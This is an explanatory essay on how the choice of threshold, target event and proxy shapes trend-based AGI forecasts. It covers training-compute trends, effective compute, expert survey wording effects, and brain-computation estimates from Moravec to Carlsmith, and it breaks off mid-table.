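# How the choice of threshold shapes trend-based forecasts of AGI

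## How a trend and a threshold combine to give a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer program that can do everything a human can do, about as well as a human. A common way to forecast when it will arrive is to extend a trend. The forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the amount of computation used to train the largest AI systems, assumes a rate of future growth, and works out the year in which the quantity will reach a threshold, meaning a level high enough for AGI. The forecaster can get most of the trend from records of past AI systems. Because AGI does not yet exist when the forecast is made, the forecaster has to estimate the threshold from something else, such as the human brain or the length of the tasks that people do at work.

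The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra (2020), an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). Cotra later told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that people's views had tended to fall into two clusters. Some expected AGI any day, because a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap. Others thought that current methods could not get there and that AGI was perhaps 70 years off. Cotra thought that so little evidence justified a much wider range of dates than either group allowed, and extending a trend was a way to estimate how likely the dates in between were. The forecast also mattered for funding, because a substantial chance of arrival within 10 to 20 years favoured work with the AI researchers of the day, whereas a date more than 30 years off would have favoured slower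 efforts, such as work with high school students.

Computation makes a convenient trend because people can count it. In a guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that data and algorithms lack standard units. It also notes that many successful AI designs existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive. Trends change pace, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

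### Training compute and run-time compute

Researchers measure the total amount of computation, which they call "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip, or of a brain if one treats it as a computer, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

An AI system needs compute first for training and then for use. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a neural network starts in a random state. Developers show it many examples, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's internal wiring so that it does better on similar cases. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example, and harder tasks tend to need longer examples or more of them. The arithmetic that the trained network does each time someone uses it is called run-time compute.

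Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses a trillion (10¹²) FLOP for each word it reads or writes. Writing a 1,000-word letter then takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training the same model on ten trillion words takes at least 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten billion times as much.

A forecast can go wrong by confusing the computing power needed to run a program with the computing power needed to train it. Cotra told Filan that forecasts from the 1990s compared the computing power of the brain with the falling price of computers, and tended to place AGI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought that this put too much probability on early dates. A computer powerful enough to run a brain-like program is of little use until someone finds the program, and training is a search for it that can take far more computing power than running it.

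### Orders of magnitude

The numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁸ is three orders of magnitude above 10²⁵. The base-10 logarithm (log₁₀) of a number gives its order of magnitude, so log₁₀ of 10²⁵ is 25. A fivefold increase is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute for frontier language models growing at this rate, fivefold a year, since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months.

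Today's level of training compute is slightly uncertain. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the most capable models need not be the ones trained with the most compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from the lower figure adds 0.7 orders of magnitude to the distance a trend has to cover, or one year at the current pace, which is minor compared with the uncertainty in most thresholds.

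### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as its much older GPT-3, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives this example, defines such improvement as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although the article argues that better training data may account for most of it.

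Effective compute puts both kinds of growth on one scale by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If developers spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run, and their methods are 100 times as efficient as those of the reference year, the run has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP. Forecasters can instead lower the threshold a hundredfold and get the same date, as long as they count the gain only once. The reference date matters when comparing forecasts. Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, while a later model from Epoch AI assumes those of 2023. If efficiency triples each year, the same training run has 27 times as much effective compute measured from 2020 as from 2023, a difference of about 1.4 orders of magnitude that comes only from the choice of reference date.

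The rate of algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate than the growth of compute. The article's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold (0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude). The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Estimating a trend in effective compute therefore takes a good deal of judgment, even before anyone chooses a threshold.

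A single multiplier may also not be able to describe the gain, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of the resulting distortion depends on exactly how one measures progress. Identifying "the same level of capability" also requires some test of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives this as one reason its website now shows an index of benchmark scores by default instead of effective compute.

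### From the gap to the date

Call today's level L, the threshold T, and the yearly growth in orders of magnitude g. After t years of steady growth the level is L × 10^(g × t). Setting this equal to T and taking logarithms gives the formula that most of these forecasts share in some form:

**years to arrival = (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ L) ÷ g**

Suppose the largest training runs stand at 10²⁶ effective FLOP and the threshold is 10³², a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, it will reach the threshold in 12 years. It would take 14 years to reach a threshold of 10³³ and 10 years to reach 10³¹. If growth is twice as fast, at 1 order of magnitude a year, effective compute will reach the original threshold in 6 years, and a tenfold change in the threshold will move the date by only one year instead of two. Forecasters are normally unsure of both the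 threshold and the growth rate, and their uncertainty about the date combines the two.

Growth rates that multiply can be added when expressed in orders of magnitude. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites estimates in which compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows almost elevenfold. In orders of magnitude, this is 0.56 plus 0.48, or slightly more than 1 a year, and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would close in just under 6 years. The compute figure is below the dashboard's fivefold, and the estimates draw on projections of companies' plans as well as past data.

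The division is exact only while growth stays constant, and fuller models let growth vary. For each future year, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies the dollars a developer could spend on a training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI becomes achievable once the product exceeds the threshold. Spending grows more slowly as it nears a ceiling, which is a share of world output. The model repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing growth rates, ceilings and the threshold at random from ranges that Epoch AI considers plausible. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of these simulations that have passed the threshold by then.

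A ceiling slows growth, so high thresholds take longer to reach. Once growth has slowed from 0.5 to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, raising the threshold tenfold adds 10 years instead of 2. The AI Futures Project's model also allows for the opposite effect, since AI that speeds up AI research can make effective compute grow faster as the threshold gets closer.

### Where thresholds come from

Forecasters have based their thresholds on different quantities. The oldest approach takes the brain's speed in FLOP/s and looks for the year in which a comparable computer becomes cheap. Cotra's report gives most weight to the compute needed to train a model of roughly the brain's size, and includes as a high estimate all the computation that animal nervous systems performed during evolution. Epoch AI's Direct Approach extends scaling laws, formulas for how a model's errors shrink as training grows,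 to the point where a judge would struggle to tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's. Other thresholds are based on what AI systems can do rather than on compute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, estimates how long human experts take on each of a set of tasks and uses these estimates to derive an AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project has added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineering at AI companies, and the revenue of the leading AI developer.

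### Event, proxy and number

To set a threshold, a forecaster must choose which event to date, which measurable quantity to use as a proxy for it, and what value of the proxy marks the event's arrival. These three choices are easy to confuse.

In Cotra's report, the event is transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra told Filan that this meant tenfold faster economic growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The proxy is the compute needed to train a single model that would have that effect if copied and put to work everywhere. The number is how many FLOP that training run would take. The forecast date is when somebody could afford the run, and Cotra's median was about 2050.

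Someone who thinks 2050 is too late may have an easier event in mind, such as AI that automates most programming but leaves the rest of the economy much as it was. Or they may accept the event but reject the proxy. Cotra granted in the interview that several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could train one model to do it, and that a shortage of data or training environments could hold developers back after the compute had become affordable. Neither point depends on the FLOP figure. They may also accept both the event and the proxy but think the figure is too high. The model's estimates of that figure span about 22 orders of magnitude, a range that a trend rising by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would take 44 years to cross. Cotra thought this uncertainty was larger than the uncertainty about whether the proxy was a good one.

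The correction depends on whether the objection is to the threshold's number, the event it represents, or the proxy used to measure progress. If only the number is wrong, the same formula gives the new date. For example, with a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, lowering the threshold by two orders of magnitude brings the date forward by four years. Choosing a different event requires a new number, and choosing a different proxy requires both a new number and a new trend.

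The AI Futures Project has used different proxies to forecast the same event, the arrival of the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In 2026 the project's forecasters estimated the date separately from the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and the three dates were close together. They doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to the event, which is an objection to using time horizon as a proxy. They have no such doubt about coding uplift, but their estimates of the required uplift differ. One forecaster sets it at 20-fold, while their full model gives 32-fold in the median case.

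## Which event the threshold is meant to mark

Forecasters who write about AGI do not all mean the same event, and one trend can reach their various events years apart. These are the events they date most often, roughly from the least demanding to the most:

- Full automation of coding. This is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.
- Automation of AI research. The AI must also choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results as well as the best human researchers, so that the company no longer needs them.
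- Automation of science and technology. Karnofsky calls this PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". The AI can do essentially all the human work needed to speed that advancement up.
- Parity with top experts. The AI is at least as good as the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the AI Futures Project, this means it could take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.
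- Transformative AI in Cotra's sense of tenfold faster economic growth. (Cotra lowered this bar somewhat in 2022.)
- Full automation of labour. Machines can do every occupation, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than people.

The ranking is only approximate. For example, AI might transform the economy without matching experts at everything. Most of the events depend only on what AI can do, but faster economic growth also requires firms to use it. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Most of the experts expected significant progress in AI but no economic transformation in the near term. Someone with that view can give an early date for expert-level AI and a late one for transformative AI without contradiction.

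Forecasters can also use the same threshold for two different events. Karnofsky uses Cotra's threshold for transformative AI to date PASTA (AI that automates scientific and technological advancement), and reports a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The same dates can apply to both events only if automating science would transform the economy without a long delay.

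### A hard case: theorems but not office work

The situation in late 2026 is roughly that AI proves major theorems while most office work carries on as before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a model like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.

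The theorems do not settle whether AI has fully automated coding, which depends on whether an AI company could do without its programmers. They may be a better guide to the automation of AI research. Patel argues that mathematicians mainly want new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a system that solves well-defined problems is worth more to the companies than to mathematicians. By Anthropic's own measure, which Patel cites, its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is far from full automation, but it suggests that AI research could become fully automated while most office work stays much the same.

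PASTA is further off, because Karnofsky's description of scientific work includes asking questions as well as doing analyses and writing papers. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. His reply is a good reason to expect a lot from AI that can't ask such questions, but that AI still wouldn't meet Karnofsky's definition of PASTA.

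Whether AI has reached parity with top experts depends on why office work has not changed. If AI cannot do the work, it has not reached parity, however good it is at mathematics, but if firms have been slow to adopt AI that can do the work, parity may already have arrived. In either case, transformative AI has not arrived, because growth has not sped up, and labour is not fully automated, because people still do manual jobs such as wiring houses. Anyone who had taken solving a Millennium Prize problem as the sign of AGI, however, would have to say that AGI arrived in 2026.

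### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much the choice of event affects the dates experts forecast. In October 2023, the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 people were contacted at working addresses, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded.

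The survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform humans at everything. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

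Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curves reach 50% in 2047 for every task (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for all occupations (774 respondents). These dates are medians of the averaged distributions and may differ from the median respondent's answer. The curves are much closer at 10%, which they reach in 2027 and 2037.

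A similar gap appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first round, which had 352 respondents, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey year | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Both groups were given the same definition, machines that outperform humans at every task, but the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the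 2047 figure partly depends on that choice.

### What the 69-year gap shows

Taken literally, the two main results are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues therefore found the gap surprising. They do not know its cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs machines would be able to take over. Thinking through real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that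 employers had to adopt the machines for the threshold to be met.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. Busy researchers answering the survey could easily have made the same mistake.

The gap therefore shows that experts' dates depend heavily on wording, and it does not measure how much harder occupations are to automate than tasks. The questions were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups of researchers is an unlikely explanation. Wording also had a much larger effect than a year's news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for the question about tasks moved by 13 years. A forecaster should not convert the gap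 into a difference between thresholds. On a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, 69 years would correspond to about 34 orders of magnitude, far more than the 22 or so that Cotra's estimates span.

Other surveys use definitions that differ more obviously. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked most of their respondents about machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar than requiring machines to do every task, because it allows exceptions and compares machines with an average worker.

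The newer survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. To qualify, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A looser description in a footnote requires AI to beat the top human performance on most such work, which is a higher standard of skill. A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered the survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

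The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. A 50% chance by 2050, given an event that is only 80% likely, is about a 40% chance overall. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or about 60% overall, so their unconditional median would fall somewhere in the later 2050s. The 2050 date is therefore close to the 2023 survey's 2047 partly by accident, and the two surveys asked different people about different events. The experts who gave the 2050 date also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, so the choice of event moves the date by about 20 years within a single survey.

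### Comparing the forecasts of late 2026

In public arguments about timelines, people often compare two dates without checking that they refer to the same event. Several prominent forecasts date from November 2026. Patel's essay on mathematics gives two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosts a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

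| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
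| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |

Patel's 2030 is a date for expert-level ability and Erdil's 2040 is a date for "full automation", so the ten-year gap is not necessarily a disagreement. Patel's introduction to the debate does not specify whether full automation includes physical jobs or requires employers to adopt the AI. If it does, Erdil could accept an earlier date for expert-level AI and still keep 2040. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by Toby Ord, gives Erdil's earlier median as 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil may have brought the forecast forward by five years, or by more if "full automation" is harder to reach than the automation of remote work.

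Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree when they consider the same event and deadline, with Erdil giving a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil attributes the difference to the idea that AI could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed stock of computing power, until a decade of progress took perhaps six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is likely and Erdil does not. They agreed that the difference in probability was not huge, though comparing 2027 with 2040 can make it seem larger.

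Definitions do not explain all disagreement, however. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Ord shows that their medians still differed greatly, although their distributions overlapped a good deal. To reduce the effect of differing definitions, the forecasting company FutureSearch compares only forecasters whose definitions overlap, namely those who predict when most purely cognitive labour will be automated.

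### Vague events and precise milestones

Some critics go further and say that terms such as AGI are too vague to forecast at all. If forecasters can't tell whether an event has happened, they can't score their forecasts or learn from their mistakes. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, ran into this problem with their own survey, which asked about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. They later saw that they should have specified "most", which could mean more than half of all professions or the professions in which most people work.

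Ord accepts that the terms are vague but still finds them useful, and compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, and rope themselves together, even though they will never be able to say exactly when they entered it. The concept becomes less useful as they get close. Ord thinks this is already happening with AGI, since a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems qualify.

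Ord's comparison suggests that an ambiguous threshold does more harm to a forecast when the predicted date is near. If people could reasonably disagree by four years about when AGI arrived, that would barely affect a forecast made in 2020 for 2050. In late 2026, the same disagreement would cover most of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2032.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by fixing precise milestones in advance. The 2023 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans", and their 50% point was 27 years away. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. People can still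 argue about how much human input the survey's wording allows, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 clearly expected such a solution far too late.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for a set of benchmarks chosen beforehand, and the median forecast on tests of AI research skills was mostly accurate. Half of those forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success over one year is only a weak reason to take that date more seriously, because forecasters can predict benchmark scores well without knowing which score, if any, amounts to high-level machine intelligence.

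A precise milestone can also miss the event that people care about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI too strictly, because its definition requires robotics, which lags behind. It adds that the definition is also too loose, because an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead lets its panel decide by majority whether AGI exists. This gives a definite answer without reducing AGI to a test, but it means that respondents are predicting the panel's judgement rather than the event itself. A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, describes how the institute confused the two in an earlier question. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario best matched reality, then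 reported the answers as the scenario's probability. An expert who is certain that a scenario will happen might still expect only 60% of the panel to recognise it. The institute has since corrected the wording.

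## The brain's computation as a threshold

The oldest forecasts of this kind use the brain's speed as the threshold and the falling price of computing as the trend. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such forecasts in the early 1970s, and his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how the estimates and dates changed over the next thirty years.

### From retinas and synapses to operations per second

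As a student, Moravec found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple computer vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it lacked hardware, and tried to work out how much. He compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec argued that the gap could close in ten years with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars.

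For the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started again from the retina, because researchers knew what it did and robot vision programs did something similar. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the arithmetic. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying these three figures gives about 10⁹ operations per second.

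Moravec estimated the whole brain's computation by multiplying the retina's by a scaling factor. In his 1988 book, he based the factor on the number of neurons, which made it about 10,000 and gave a threshold of 10¹³ operations per second. In his 1998 book, he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. This raised the factor to 100,000 and the threshold to 10¹⁴.

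In the first version, a $10,000 computer would reach the threshold by about 2020 or 2030, and in the second, a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030. The second forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date hardly changed because data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster than before. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, likewise expected the hardware to be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

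Other forecasters counted synapses, the connections between neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) reviews these estimates. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. His 2005 book gives figures from 10¹⁴, based on software that locates sounds, to 10¹⁹, for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used estimates like these to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

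Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also based his forecast on hardware. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020, but the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached only about 4 × 10¹⁷ that year. His dates for human-level AI could still prove right, but the hardware forecast behind them was much too optimistic.

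### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to estimate the threshold itself. Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software and enough memory. This may be more than the minimum required. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to learn how many are enough to build one.

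Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that what happens inside a cell matters to performance only if it affects the signals that the cell sends. A model can then leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation is a multiplication:

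| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP needed per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for the whole brain** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The firing rates are much lower than those Kurzweil and Bostrom used, mainly because spikes take energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Correcting the rate from 100 or 200 spikes per second to 1 lowers the older estimates by about two orders of magnitude.

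The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike is for adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. The high figure of 100 includes a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a signal's effect rises and fades, plus some room for other complications.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons, this takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s for very simple model neurons and 10¹⁷ for the classic biophysical Hodgkin–Huxley model. Carlsmith guesses that learning adds 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which also fits the range. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, to add little.

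The components all fit the same range, but Carlsmith did not estimate them independently. He started with 1 FLOP per spike and then observed that allowing up to 100 times more would cover most of the complications. The range is therefore better read as one simple model with a generous margin than as several estimates that agree.

### How much biological detail matters

Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what a model can leave out. For example, Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update, which is at or above the top of the range.

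Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models assume. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers, although one hidden layer was enough once they removed the effects of one type of receptor. By Carlsmith's calculation, the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his range.

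Carlsmith treats this as real but weak evidence for a higher threshold. A smaller network might be enough, and the brain's performance may not depend on the exact timing and voltage that the network was trained to predict. The computation needed to predict a thing's behaviour is also a poor guide to what the thing itself can compute, since predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer.

Some specialists would include far more detail than Carlsmith does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, if the simulation modelled averaged groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, if it modelled the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on copying whole brains into computers, attendees thought the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is entirely above Carlsmith's main range. The attendees were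 not a random sample, and copying a brain may take more detail than matching its performance. Carlsmith's interviewees were not representative either, and he suspects that they leaned towards low numbers.

There are also good reasons to think that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too high. Carlsmith tries the mechanistic method on a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ it actually delivers. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. One study found that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons follows only about ten underlying variables, which suggests that a model might not need to represent every neuron.

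Estimates also depend on how efficient the brain is. Evolution had to grow it from slow, unreliable cells and run it on about 20 watts. Engineers face none of these limits and may find ways to do the same tasks with less computation. On the other hand, evolution has had a very long time to exploit any biological mechanism that helps, including ones that neuroscientists can't yet measure. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing overall, and his question also favors them because it asks only how much computation is enough.

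### Estimates from brain regions, energy and communication

Carlsmith checks the range with three other methods. One of them, the functional method, generalises what Moravec did with the retina. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Moravec's 10⁹ operations covered only detecting edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy or synapses. Scaling up by these ratios gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain from Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the networks.

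Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, he has to guess what share of the visual cortex does the same job and how much more computation the classifier would need to match a person. The first question may not have an answer, and he likens it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. His guesses, which he admits are largely made up, lead to totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

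The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per operation, which would put the upper limit at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In principle, the brain could avoid this limit by computing without erasing anything. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely because it would take extremely efficient machinery, and a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

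The communication method estimates the brain's computation by comparing how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts found that supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each unit of communication per second, and applying this ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, instead compared the brain with a single V100 chip. He roughly estimated that the chip moves at least ten times as much data per second as the brain, which suggests that the brain performs no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith gives neither much weight.

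### What four orders of magnitude do to the date

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. The mechanistic range spans four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings or about 33 years. For a concrete case, take a buyer with $10,000. In 2020 that bought one V100, with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Extending the trend in both directions gives these dates:

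| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Year a $10,000 computer reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of the mechanistic range) | 2012 |
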